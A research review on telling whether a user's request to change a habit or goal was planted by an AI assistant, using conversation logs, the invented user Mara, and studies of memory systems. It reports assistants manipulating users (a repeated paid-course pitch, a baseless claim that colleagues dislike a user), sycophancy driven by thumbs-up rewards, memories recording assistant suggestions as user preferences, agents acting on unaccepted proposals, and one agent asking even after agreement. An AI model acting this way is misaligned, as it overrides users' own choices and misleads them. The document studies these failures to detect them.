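# Detecting requests that an AI assistant planted in its user: evidence from conversation logs

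## What a seeded request is

A seeded request is a request that the user of an AI assistant would not have made, or would not have made then, without something the assistant suggested earlier. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for more than facts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a faulty ChatGPT update, reports that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year before. An assistant helping with a quarrel, a diet or a career sometimes also suggests something the user didn't ask about, such as drinking less, calling an estranged brother or considering another line of work. If the user asks for help doing that some messages later, anyone studying how the assistant affects people has to work out what the request is evidence of.

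The usual material is a log, the stored text of a conversation with each message labelled as the user's or the assistant's. Each message is one turn, and a multi-turn log holds several exchanges in order. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) cut such logs into overlapping units, each consisting of the conversation so far, the assistant's response, and the user's next message. Some 14,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection yielded around 50,000 units. They used the user's next message as information about what the response should have been. This makes sense when the user complains that the assistant ignored an instruction, but less sense when the user takes up an idea that the response introduced. A request may in any case come many turns after the remark that prompted it. A log also leaves out whatever the user did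 away from the screen, such as a talk with a friend or a bad meeting.

The requests at issue are requests for change, in which users ask for help altering their own goals, habits, views, relationships or plans. "Help me stop saying yes to everything at work" is a request for change, but "Shorten this email" is not. A suggestion is an assistant turn, or part of one, that puts forward a goal or an action the user had not asked about. For example, an assistant asked for a pasta recipe makes a suggestion if it adds that the user could eat less meat, but not if it only supplies the recipe.

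A request is ordinarily the best evidence of what a person wants, but when the assistant spoke first, the request is partly a product of the system under evaluation. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) formally models an interaction as a series of steps. At each step, what the system does and how it presents the options can change the world, the person's beliefs about it and the person's preferences. A request at step nine therefore reflects preferences that the first eight steps may have altered. If a system satisfies every stated wish, its score for doing so doesn't show whether it respects its users or shapes what they come to want.

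That does not make every prompt from an assistant suspect, because people often do not know what they want until they see it. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method on this observation. Its simulated user can ask only for wishes it has already formed, and it forms a new one when the assistant asks about it or shows an example. For instance, someone who wanted a poem about "an animal" reads a draft about a dog and realises that the animal should be a pet. New wishes therefore normally follow assistant turns that touched on them, as they should when the assistant is helping well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge assuming that their simulated users already lean toward the wishes they discover. Real users may instead begin with no direction and construct a wish from what the assistant offers. A log would look the same in either case for a poem about a cat, where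 the difference matters little, but it might also look the same for a decision to leave a marriage, where the difference matters more.

The difference matters because people and software treat requests as consent. An assistant with access to a calendar and a bank card may go straight from "help me be more assertive" to booking the course. User approval can also serve as a training signal. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a mental-health chatbot using a model that predicts 39 user behaviours, including voicing a commitment to change. A system of this kind could be rewarded when a user voices a wish that the system had suggested.

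### Origin, dependence and legitimacy

Three questions about a seeded request are easily confused but call for different evidence: who raised the idea first (origin), whether the user would have asked anyway (dependence), and whether the influence was acceptable (legitimacy).

An assistant-first request is one whose main idea appears in the assistant's text before it appears in the user's. Identifying one is mostly a matter of reading the conversation, but it can be hard to decide what the main idea is, since the assistant may only have found a word for something the user had already described at length. *IdeaLens* (2026), a study of long documents rather than chats, separates who wrote the words from who had the ideas. Given documents that an AI had written from human ideas, its detector classed 94.7% as human, while Pangram, a detector that judges by wording, classed only 43.8% as human.

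Asking users where a request came from is a poor substitute for checking the log. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 184 people thought up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and then wrote a sentence about each one, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes alone. A week later they had to say where each idea had come from. The odds of a correct answer were 95% lower when the AI had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence than when the participant had done both. This was the worst case in the experiment, and it closely resembles a user taking up an assistant's suggestion and asking for it in their own words a few days later. Participants also overestimated how well they had remembered.

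A seeded request depends on the assistant's suggestion, meaning that without it the user would not have asked, or not then. The log records only what happened after the suggestion, so an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it, for instance by generating continuations from the same point with the suggestion removed. Including timing widens the definition considerably. If the assistant's remark leads someone to ask about assertiveness this afternoon, the request is seeded even if they would otherwise have asked after next year's appraisal. An evaluator who reports that a user "would have asked anyway" should therefore say within what period.

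Whether a request is seeded depends on whether the user would have made it without the assistant's prompting, not on who raised the idea first. Suppose a man has decided to quit smoking and means to ask the assistant for a plan that evening, but has not mentioned it yet. While helping with his running schedule, the assistant remarks that quitting would improve his times, and he asks for the plan. His request is assistant-first but not seeded, because he would have asked anyway. Now suppose a woman says in passing that she ought to start painting again. Ten turns later the assistant offers to find room for painting in her week, and she asks for a timetable. Her request is seeded even though it is not assistant-first, because she would have let the idea drop without the reminder.

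Whether a request was seeded is also a separate question from whether the assistant acted properly. Improper seeding is seeding by manipulative means or against the user's interests, so it excludes useful advice that the user takes up. If someone pastes in a week of blood-pressure readings to have them put in a table, and the assistant points out that they are high and suggests less salt, the user may then ask for low-salt recipes only because of the assistant. Hardly anyone would object. An assistant can also act improperly without seeding a request. For example, a man who has already decided to resign asks about notice periods, and the assistant tells him, without evidence, that his colleagues want him gone. He then asks for a resignation letter, as he would have done anyway. The falsehood is unacceptable even though it seeded nothing, and a test that looks only for seeded requests will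 miss it.

Whether an influence is acceptable is partly up to the person being influenced. Two earlier papers use the term "preference-change preferences" for people's wishes about how their own wishes change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) concludes that there is strong reason to want influences that are not manipulative, are meant to serve the person's best interests, and help with the person's goals. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, which people start for themselves, with manipulation, which an outside party carries out deliberately and without permission. It also holds that people can be manipulated even when they see how the pressure works.

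*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, uses a somewhat different standard. In its framework, harm occurs when people come to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act against their values. Neither a change in behaviour nor deference to the assistant is bad in itself. Transcripts seldom show what a person's values are, so the study mostly measured the potential for harm. In the few conversations where users later expressed regret, it treated the regret as a sign that harm had occurred. The absence of regret in a log is only weak evidence that no harm occurred, since people may regret something and never come back to tell the chatbot.

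Checking whether the user was pleased doesn't help much either. Sharma and colleagues found that the conversations they had flagged for moderate or severe potential drew a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. For the faulty ChatGPT update, OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in training. Users in the trial seemed to like the result, but the company later concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, also cautions that users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

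European law similarly separates dependence from legitimacy. *Article 5* of the EU's AI Act bans certain subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so cause them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the official guidelines treat this causal link as a separate condition, in addition to the four they list. The ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, so its threshold is well above the one for improper seeding as defined here.

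### Mara's request

Mara, an invented user, asks an assistant for help with a draft reply to a colleague who wants her to take over his half of a presentation. She apologises three times in the draft. The assistant rewrites it and adds that she apologises a lot and could work on being assertive. The next six turns, three from each side, are about the wording of the reply and then the slides. Then Mara asks for a plan to become more assertive. The conversation has four versions.

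| Version | What is different in the log | Who raised it first? | Would she have asked anyway? | Was the influence acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing in Mara's own words points toward wanting to be more assertive | The assistant | Perhaps not; the log cannot settle it | Nothing in the log counts against it |
| B | She had already written that she always gives in | Mara named the problem, the assistant the remedy | Quite possibly | Nothing in the log counts against it |
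| C | She had asked what she should work on | The assistant, at her invitation | Probably not for this particular plan | Yes, if the advice is sound |
| D | The assistant makes the suggestion three times and ties it to a paid course | The assistant | Unclear | Doubtful at best |

Most people would call the request in Version A planted, but the log shows only that it is assistant-first. Mara's three apologies support the assistant's remark, but they do not show that she wanted to change, and her silence over the next six turns does not show that she agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses this last point for standing arrangements under which an assistant would act on the user's behalf: a user who moves on without answering a proposal has not accepted it. Whether Mara builds on the suggestion, revises it or ignores it is separate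 evidence. Even so, she may have had the same thought about herself for years and never typed it.

In version B, whether Mara or the assistant raised the main idea first depends on how broadly the evaluator defines it. Mara did if the idea is to stop giving in, but the assistant did if it is to follow a programme of assertiveness training. A search for the word "assertive" would find it first in the assistant's turn and miss Mara's complaint. B also looks more like discovery, in Kim and colleagues' sense, than like a wish the assistant created from nothing.

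Version C suggests that dependence is a poor measure of wrongdoing. Mara's open question named no goal, so the assistant's answer still counts as a suggestion, and her request probably depends heavily on it. If the assistant had said "delegating", she might well have asked for a plan to delegate. C could easily be more strongly seeded than A, even though the assistant gave her what she asked for.

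Version D gives grounds for complaint, and Mara's ability to recognize the sales pitch does little to change that. It is less clear whether the pitch caused her request. She might have asked after the first, plain remark, in which case the repetition and the paid course were improper but did not cause the request. To find out, an evaluator would have to remove the pressure but keep the original remark, which is a different comparison from removing the suggestion altogether.

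## Tracing a request back through the transcript

An evaluator can establish from a transcript who raised an idea first more easily than anything else about Mara's request, but doing so still takes several steps. The evaluator splits the request into separate ideas, decides which differently worded passages express the same idea, and finds where each speaker first expressed each one. The evaluator then labels what the user did with the assistant's suggestion in later turns.

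### Finding the first mention

Suppose Mara writes, "Can you make me a plan to become more assertive before my review in March?" The evaluator traces the plan, the wish to be more assertive and the March review separately, because they can have different origins. In version A, nothing Mara wrote earlier points toward assertiveness, so that idea comes from the assistant, while the review is her own contribution. Whether the whole request counts as assistant-first depends on its main idea, which the evaluator can find by deleting each concept in turn and seeing what remains. Here the main idea is assertiveness, because the plan has no goal without it, whereas the request still makes sense without the review.

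The evaluator then reads the log from the beginning and notes the first turn in which the user expressed each concept and the first in which the assistant did. Speaker labels can mislead because users paste in emails, articles and other chatbots' answers, all of which the log labels as the user's words. If Mara had pasted in a message from her colleague telling her to toughen up, the idea would first appear in a user turn, although neither she nor the assistant had come up with it. Keeping the supporting passage with each note lets a second reader check it. Chen and colleagues do this in software that tracks arrangements between a user and an assistant. Each entry in its ledger records the proposer, the current status and the evidence from the dialogue.

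Skipping messages that make sense on their own saves effort, but it assumes that they owe nothing to the assistant. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the later user turns in 350 real conversations, most of them from WildChat. The model classed 36.4% of these turns as new, self-contained requests, 30.5% as concrete feedback on an earlier answer, and 33.1% as referring back without such feedback, as in "Reflect on your response". So nearly two-thirds of later turns depended on something earlier, though sometimes on the user's own words. The sample came from keyword searches for subjects such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and conversations about personal matters may look different.

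In that study, a message is "self-contained" if an assistant could answer it without seeing the rest of the conversation, even if the idea was not the user's own. Mara's request would very likely count, since any assistant could write her a plan without knowing about the email. Requests for change will often be self-contained, because people tend to state a goal in full when they ask for help with it. An evaluator who skipped self-contained messages would miss many of the cases that matter.

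Matching paraphrases is harder than matching words. The strictest method reduces words to their dictionary forms and looks for exact matches. It treats "apologised" and "apologises" as the same word but does not match "I always give in" with "more assertive". Looser methods compare numerical representations of meaning or use a language model to check whether two passages express the same idea. They find more true matches but also more false ones.

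Loose matches are less reliable where true matches are rare. In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used a language model to judge whether shoppers had visited a product that an AI assistant had named to them. A human reader who did not know the model's judgments confirmed 93% of the matches it had found in the day after the assistant's answer, but only 54% of those from earlier weeks, when true matches were rare. An evaluator could have the same problem when searching months of Mara's old messages for any sign that she wanted to be more assertive. Most of those messages will be unrelated, so a larger share of the apparent matches will be wrong, and those errors would make the idea look like hers.

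For version B, it makes sense to run the trace twice, once with a narrow matching rule and once with a broad one. If the two runs give different first speakers, the evaluator should report the request's origin as unresolved.

Mara's draft contained three apologies, which led the assistant to tell her that she apologises a lot, so part of the idea came from her. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes a program that traces assistant text in this way. The program starts from a passage in an assistant's turn, scores the earlier turns by how much they contributed to it, and repeats the process for each assistant turn it finds until it reaches text from a user or a system prompt. In one airline conversation, an agent promises a refund from the customer's travel insurance. A single pass over the transcript points to the turn just before, a cancellation notice that doesn't mention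 insurance. The repeated search reaches the customer's statement that they were ill and the user ID that had let the agent look up the policy.

Across four models, single-pass methods found 11–38% of the original sources, while the repeated search found 82–94%. Language models produced the reference answers, people checked samples of them, and the conversations mostly involved agents calling tools. The more basic limitation for seeded requests is that the program stops when it reaches a user's turn. It can explain why the assistant brought up assertiveness but not why Mara asked for a plan. An evaluator could run the same search on her message, but the scores would show which earlier text helps a model predict her words, not what led her to write them.

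### What the user did with the suggestion

The turns after a suggestion show whether the user accepted it, built on it, revised it, rejected it or ignored it. Chen and colleagues counted such responses in WildChat. They drew a random sample of English conversations with at least three user turns and processed 1,796 of them, which contained 9,410 assistant turns that a user had answered. One language model picked out possible suggestions, and another checked each against the request before it and the reply after it, leaving 395 suggestions. The replies below are invented examples of how a user might answer the remark that Mara could work on being assertive.

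| Response | Example reply | Count | Share of 395 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit acceptance (moves the proposal forward without agreeing to it) | "What would I write instead of sorry?" | 163 | 41.3% |
| No uptake | "Now shorten the second slide." | 96 | 24.3% |
| Revision | "It's more that I can't say no." | 85 | 21.5% |
| Explicit acceptance | "Yes, I'd like to." | 29 | 7.3% |
| Rejection | "I'd rather be polite." | 14 | 3.5% |
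| Scoped acceptance (agrees within limits) | "With colleagues, yes, but not at home." | 8 | 2.0% |

These percentages do not apply to suggestions like the one Mara received. Chen and colleagues define a proposal as a choice the assistant makes about how it will proceed, such as offering to go through a document one chapter at a time. They exclude advice for the user to carry out, so their method would not have counted the remark about assertiveness. Accepting a way of working takes the user almost no effort, and they can see the result in the next message. Adopting a personal goal takes much more effort, and there is no reason to expect people to do it at the same rate.

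The labels are still useful for personal goals, and so is the observation that people seldom give a plain answer. Users accepted or rejected a proposal outright in 51 of the 395 cases, about 13%. Of the 179 proposals that could have set up a lasting arrangement, users explicitly accepted 6.7% and implicitly accepted 53.6%. An evaluator will therefore spend most of the time on replies that carry a suggestion forward without endorsing it. For example, a user who asks "What would I write instead of sorry?" may have decided to change, or may just want to finish one email.

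*Having Lunch Now* (2025) comes closer to everyday goals. It describes an agent that checked in with people about their plans twice a day for two weeks. On average, users complied with the agent in 8.6% of their turns in a conversation, ignored it in 24.0%, and described upcoming actions in 21.5%. These are shares of users' turns, so they don't show what proportion of suggestions people took up. They suggest that ignoring the agent is common even among people who have signed up to discuss their plans.

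An uptake rate also depends on which suggestions the evaluator counts and how long the evaluator waits for a response. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that lets healthcare staff query a database of patient records in ordinary language. They labelled turns in which users accepted a follow-up question suggested by the tool separately from questions users wrote themselves. The tool made 249 suggestions, but 66 of them came in the last message of a session, so users could not reply. Users accepted 60 of the other 183, or 32.8%. Counting the 66 as refusals would have lowered the rate to 24.1%.

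Lee and colleagues looked for acceptance only in the next user turn. That rule suits a database query, but it would record that Mara had not accepted the suggestion, because she spends her next three turns on the email and the slides before she asks for the plan. For requests for change, the evaluator needs to follow a suggestion to the end of the log and preferably into later conversations. There should also be a label for uncertain cases. The classification scheme in *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) runs from direct use of the AI's output to rejection, and includes an option for conversations where the transcript does not allow a judgement. Without such an option, labellers put the uncertain cases under "accepted" or "ignored", depending on their habits.

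### Concept provenance

First-mention tracing compares only two speakers, so it can't show whether the user might have arrived at the idea without help. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a method called concept provenance, which adds a comparison with other people. The method was designed for search queries that researchers generate with language models to test search engines. A realistic query should contain only what a person would know before searching. One task describes a friend who is worried about their health after a trip to Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might search for the disease and its symptoms in humans, but a model wrote a query containing "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", terms that the searcher would more likely learn from the results.

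Ma and colleagues sort each concept in a query into a zone by comparing it with the task description (the "backstory"), with queries that real people wrote after reading only that description, and with documents that answer the question. The table lists their zones alongside a proposed adaptation to requests for change. The test results for search queries do not carry over to this adaptation.

| Zone | Original test, for a search query | Adapted test, for a request for change | Mara's request, version A |
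|---|---|---|---|
| Backstory-supported | The task description contains the concept or a close paraphrase | The user's earlier messages contain it | None |
| Human-central | At least 10% of people given the task used it | Many comparable users raised it without a suggestion | "More assertive", if many did |
| Human-tail | Some people used it, but fewer than 10% | A few comparable users raised it without a suggestion | "More assertive", if a few did |
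| Generic | A very common or uninformative term | The same | "Plan" |
| Answer-side | No person used it, the description lacks it, and it is prominent in relevant documents | Neither the user nor comparable users raised it, but the assistant did | "More assertive", if none did |
| Unassigned | None of the above | None of the above | "Review in March" |

A concept that meets several tests goes into the first zone that fits, in the order shown. The intrusion rate of a query is then:

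*answer-side concepts in the query ÷ all non-generic concepts in the query*

Across 77,004 queries from eight models, answer-side concepts made up 7.40% of non-generic concepts and appeared in 97 of the 100 search tasks. The denominator of that percentage includes unassigned concepts.

In version A, Mara's request has two non-generic concepts, "more assertive" and "review in March". If no comparable user raised assertiveness unprompted, the rate is one half. In version B, it falls to zero if the evaluator accepts "I always give in" as a paraphrase, and stays at one half otherwise. Versions C and D score the same as A because the rate measures only where the words could have come from. It doesn't reflect that Mara invited the suggestion in C or that the assistant was selling a course in D.

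Longer messages also dilute the intrusion rate. When Ma and colleagues told the models to write as experts, the average rate fell from 6.84% to 5.60%, but the share of queries with at least one answer-side concept rose from 33.5% to 41.5% because the queries were longer. Mara could add eight details about her office and bring her rate down to a tenth without changing who thought of assertiveness. For a request for change, checking whether the main idea is answer-side makes more sense than calculating a proportion.

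The order of the zones also needs changing. The original scheme never counts a concept that real people used as answer-side, because it aims to find things a searcher could not plausibly have written. Applied to Mara, that rule would classify assertiveness as human-central whenever enough other users raise it unprompted, and the record would no longer show that the assistant raised it first in her conversation. The evaluator should record separately who raised the goal first and how often similar people raise it without a suggestion. The first concerns origin, and the second is some evidence about dependence because it gives a rough idea of how likely Mara was to have asked anyway. Measuring the second requires a reasonable set of comparable users, but nobody has a ready-made collection of people who brought in an over-apologetic email and received no advice about it.

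Human checks of the original method give reason for caution. Three annotators examined 220 concepts that the software had marked as answer-side and judged that 45.5% would have required research. Including concepts that some people would know from personal experience raises the figure to 68.2%, which Ma and colleagues call relaxed precision. The annotators traced the remainder, nearly a third, to the task description or to common knowledge. Common knowledge is likely to be a bigger problem with personal goals than with prion diseases, because users already know about goals such as being assertive, exercising more or drinking less. The method works best on unusual ideas, such as a named therapy or a particular course, and rather poorly on the familiar goals that make up most requests for change.

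Using several language models as annotators would not fix this. Ma and colleagues found that models agreed strongly with one another (0.791 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but only weakly with people (0.21 to 0.37). They attribute this to the models' shared bias of projecting their own knowledge onto the searcher. Human readers are therefore still needed to judge where Mara's idea came from, even when two models agree.

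### Clicked suggestions

Some interfaces show suggestions as buttons or tags, and a click on one is better evidence of uptake than any similarity in wording. The click identifies which suggestion the user chose and when, so nobody has to judge whether two phrasings express the same idea. Interface records can also show whether the user looked at the suggestion. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a tool that displayed a tag when it had a suggestion. Writers opened 459 of 1,100 suggestions and kept writing without opening the other 641. If a writer later used an idea from one of those 641, they must have found it somewhere else. Chat transcripts seldom show whether the user read a suggestion. The comment about assertiveness came after a rewritten email, and Mara may have copied the email without reading any further.

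A click still does not show that the user wanted the suggested item beforehand. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, reports that users chose a suggested follow-up as their next action 4.3% of the time when one was available. Of the suggestions they selected, 89% were among the first two, which the service displayed by default. Users may have chosen those because they were the best or because they were the easiest to reach. *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports on Baidu's search assistant, which offers three suggested questions after each answer. In that study, training the system on earlier clicks raised the share of turns with a click from 20.81% to 25.28%. Such training makes a system better at producing suggestions people will click on, whether or not they already had those questions in mind.

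Suggested-question buttons can also make a first-mention trace unreliable. Clicking one may send its text as the user's next message. If the exported log keeps that message but omits the buttons, the assistant's idea first appears in a user turn, even though the user didn't write it. Before crediting a user with an idea, the evaluator should check whether the interface offered ready-made messages and whether the export marks them.

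### What the transcript leaves open

Even a flawless trace shows only who wrote something first. Mara may have thought of her request independently of the assistant's earlier remark, since people leave much of what they are thinking out of their messages. For *ThoughtTrace* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues asked 1,058 people to chat with an assistant while privately noting why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply. On a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage), the messages averaged 3.22 for how well they covered the reasons behind them. Three leading models of early 2026 tried to infer the reasons from the conversation, and their guesses scored 2.93 for similarity to what people had noted.

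Users' messages revealed even less about their reactions to the assistant's replies, with an average coverage score of only 2.00. The private notes from the same conversations contained 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages. A user who appears to ignore a suggestion may have disliked it, or may have liked it and kept the thought for later. Jin and colleagues warn that asking people to write down their thoughts can sharpen them, so the notes are an imperfect record too. But they are closer to Mara's reasons than anything an evaluator could extract from her messages alone.

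The log may also omit earlier mentions. Mara may have told the assistant about her trouble saying no in a conversation last month that the evaluator does not have, or the assistant may have drawn on a stored memory of her that is missing from the transcript. In either case, the first mention in the available text would not be the actual first mention, so the report of a trace should state which conversations it covered.

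The log usually doesn't show what the user eventually does, either. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 episodes in which people sought help with buying something, most often a place to stay. The assistant offered options or pointed to places to buy in 52 of them. In 49 of the 67 episodes, the user wrote nothing further about the purchase. The other 18 contained 47 follow-up messages, in which people asked about prices, compared options and narrowed their requirements. Nobody wrote that they had bought anything, decided to buy it or given up on the purchase.

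Tannenbaum does not treat these zeros as a failure to persuade, since a person who books a hotel has little reason to come back and report it. He separates the advice an assistant gives, the decision a user records and the change that would not have happened without the assistant, and argues that each needs its own evidence. Simply counting conversations with a later user message would be misleading, because in five of the 23 that had one, it concerned an unrelated task. The sample is small, comes from a company that sells services for improving brands' visibility in AI answers, and relies on labels from a single AI assistant that no human panel checked. Still, the gap in the record is what one would expect, and it is probably wider for personal goals, since becoming more assertive, unlike booking a hotel, has no obvious date on which to report success.

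Researchers can recover some outcomes by linking conversations to other records. Iannelli and Ai, who work for a company in the same line of business, did so with a panel of people who had agreed to share their AI conversations and web browsing. They applied a first-mention filter, keeping only answers in which the assistant named a shop before the user did, and dropped people who had visited that shop in the past week. Of the answers shoppers received that named a specific product, 2.07% were followed by a visit to that product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks. On days when shoppers opened any product page at the shop, 44% viewed a product from their own answer. When the researchers substituted a similar answer that someone else had received, the figure was 1.5%.

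That substitution makes it unlikely that people were just looking at popular products, and it is much stronger evidence than the order in which words appear in a log. It does not rule out that the shopper already wanted the product before asking, as Iannelli and Ai acknowledge. They propose randomising which of several suitable products the assistant names and measuring the visits that follow. This can't be done with a finished conversation like Mara's, so the closest alternative is to replay her log without the suggestion.

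## How stored memory turns suggestions into the user's stated wishes

Many assistants keep notes on their users between conversations, and those notes can hide where an idea came from. A language model typically writes them as short statements, such as "Prefers window seats", and the assistant receives them as background in later sessions. The model might record the assistant's suggestion as the user's preference even if the user responded by changing the subject. An evaluator who has only a later session would not see the suggestion, and the note would seem to confirm that the wish was the user's own.

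In tests by Chen and colleagues, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over ones read by celebrities. The invented user replied by asking when her passport expired, but LangMem, a memory tool for AI agents, stored that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". When she later asked for another audiobook, agents built on four models all followed this supposed preference without checking. One wrote that it was acting on "your preference for author narration".

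### Telling acceptance from silence

The audiobook case comes from a benchmark of 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement. Half concern preferences, and the rest concern tasks the assistant would take over or conventions it would follow. In one scenario, the assistant offers to accept all invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. Chen and colleagues wrote five matched histories for each scenario, giving 800 test instances. Each history spans 18 sessions over two to five months.

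| History | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accepted | The user makes this the default |
| Unacknowledged | The user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans |
| Absent | The assistant never makes the offer |
| Revised | The user accepts, but in a later session tells the assistant to ask before replying |
| Scoped | The user accepts only for invitations from painting-class friends |

Months later, the user mentions that someone from work has invited them to birthday drinks. The agent should accept on the user's behalf in the first history and ask before replying in the second. The benchmark's main score, Sensitivity, compares these two histories:

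*Sensitivity = pairs in which the agent acts after acceptance and asks after silence ÷ all pairs tested*

A pair counts only if both decisions are right. Otherwise, an agent that always acts or always asks would get half the cases right regardless of what the user had said. Chen and colleagues also tested OpenJarvis, a personal agent, running on a DeepSeek model. It behaved appropriately in 69% of individual cases across the five histories but had a Sensitivity of only 0.06, because it nearly always asked, even when the user had already agreed.

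Four memory systems, each paired with four models, scored between 0.00 and 0.23. Choosing between the right action and a question by coin toss would score 0.25 on average. Agents given the complete conversations instead of memories scored 0.03 to 0.14, so lossy memories are only part of the problem. The scoring is somewhat strict, since it penalises an agent that acts on an unaccepted proposal but states its assumption. Removing this penalty raised the score of Hermes, another personal agent, from 0.21 to 0.37 with a Qwen model and had little effect on the other results.

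The comparison between the unacknowledged and absent histories is more informative about seeded requests, because the user agrees to nothing in either. When agents had the full conversations, they carried out an action 23 to 44 percentage points more often if the assistant had once proposed it and the user had ignored it than if the assistant had never proposed it. An ignored suggestion can therefore still affect what an agent does months later. The benchmark does not test whether users later ask for help with what the assistant suggested, and its arrangements are more modest than a personal goal.

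### Write, retrieve, act

Before a suggestion affects a later session, the system writes a memory of it, retrieves that memory when it seems relevant, and acts on it. Chen and colleagues checked at which of these steps each system lost the record of whether the user had agreed. LangMem made 46% of its errors at the writing step. A-Mem, which stores the dialogue itself, kept this record in 94% of pairs but retrieved it in none, because a brief "yes" has little in common with a later request about, say, returning scarves. With MemOS, 47% of errors occurred even though the agent had been given the relevant evidence.

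An evaluator should worry most about information lost when the system writes a memory. The original exchange remains in the store after a failed retrieval, but if the system has replaced it with "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks", the evaluator needs the old transcript to discover that the user never stated that preference.

People often carry a proposal forward without agreeing to it, as the WildChat replies showed, so Chen and colleagues also tested what memory systems do with such replies. In 40 scenarios where the user had explicitly accepted a proposal, they replaced the user's "Yes, exactly. Always do that for me" with messages such as "Email me the schedule and the address." The table gives the share of retained memories that presented the proposal as a general preference of the user, excluding proposals that the system did not store.

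| Memory system | User agreed explicitly | User carried the proposal forward | User ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| MemOS | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| LangMem | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

A preference in LangMem's store is very weak evidence that the user agreed to anything. The same entry in Mem0 or MemOS is stronger evidence. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from 40 scenarios, with one model writing the memories.

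An audit of Hermes and OpenJarvis, two agents that manage their own memories, found a similar problem. The agents stored only 22–65% of ignored proposals, but they recorded 86–100% of those as confirmed information or facts about the user. Overall, about 19–63% of all ignored proposals became "facts", depending on the agent and model.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, found lower rates with a different method. They gave seven models seven sets of memory-writing instructions and had them summarise customer-service conversations. When the assistant had suggested a standing choice that the user neither accepted nor repeated, the models kept the suggestion in 27.4% of cases. They presented it as the user's own in 47.4% of those, or 13% of all cases. The rate of misattribution depended heavily on the instructions. Across all the types of unauthorised claim in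 the study, models instructed to leave out source information misattributed 92–100% of the claims they kept, compared with 18–69% for models instructed to frame the assistant's ideas as recommendations. The failure is common, but its frequency in one product is weak evidence of how often it occurs in another.

### From a stored wish back to the user

A stored wish can lead to a request only if it reaches the user again, usually through something the assistant says. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied this step with 300 simulated users, who talked to a support assistant over 80 sessions, with and without memory. They tracked personal details such as occupation and marital status. With memory, 38% of the assistant's replies carried forward a detail from an earlier session, often by taking it for granted. Users mostly did not correct these mentions. The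 session summaries then recorded uncorrected details that the assistant had introduced, even though the instructions were to record only what the user had said.

Memory made no clear difference to how much users disclosed in their opening messages. In later turns, after the assistant had replied, 18.5% of messages disclosed a detail outright with memory and 12.1% without it. Each time the assistant mentioned a detail, further mentions became more likely, so removing the assistant's mentions reduced later disclosure by about twice as much as their effect on the next message alone would predict.

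The experiment covered facts about people, and most of the details carried forward were correct. A user told that she is a nurse knows whether that is true, but she may be less sure if told that she has been meaning to become more assertive. Goals could therefore be more open to this kind of repetition, but the experiment did not test them. Evaluators can still check when a request was made. If it came in the opening message of a session, nothing the assistant said in that session can have prompted it, but if it came just after the assistant mentioned a stored goal, it could well be a response to that.

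### A ledger of proposals

Chen and colleagues propose adding a "Grounding Layer" to existing memory systems. In dialogue research, "grounding" is how speakers establish what they have both accepted. The layer's central part is the ledger described earlier, which records who proposed an arrangement, its status and the supporting evidence, along with any limits the user set and any earlier version. The status can be confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected, and an assistant's proposal stays pending until the user accepts it. Before the agent does anything with consequences, such as sending a message or making a purchase, a second component checks the action against the ledger. A third searches the original dialogue for proposals or revisions that the ledger may have missed.

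Keeping this information in separate fields seems to make agents less likely to act on assistant suggestions that the user hasn't accepted. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, agents acted on 68% of these suggestions when the memory gave no source, and on 63% when its wording identified them as the assistant's. Adding a correct label in a separate field lowered these figures to 18% and 12%.

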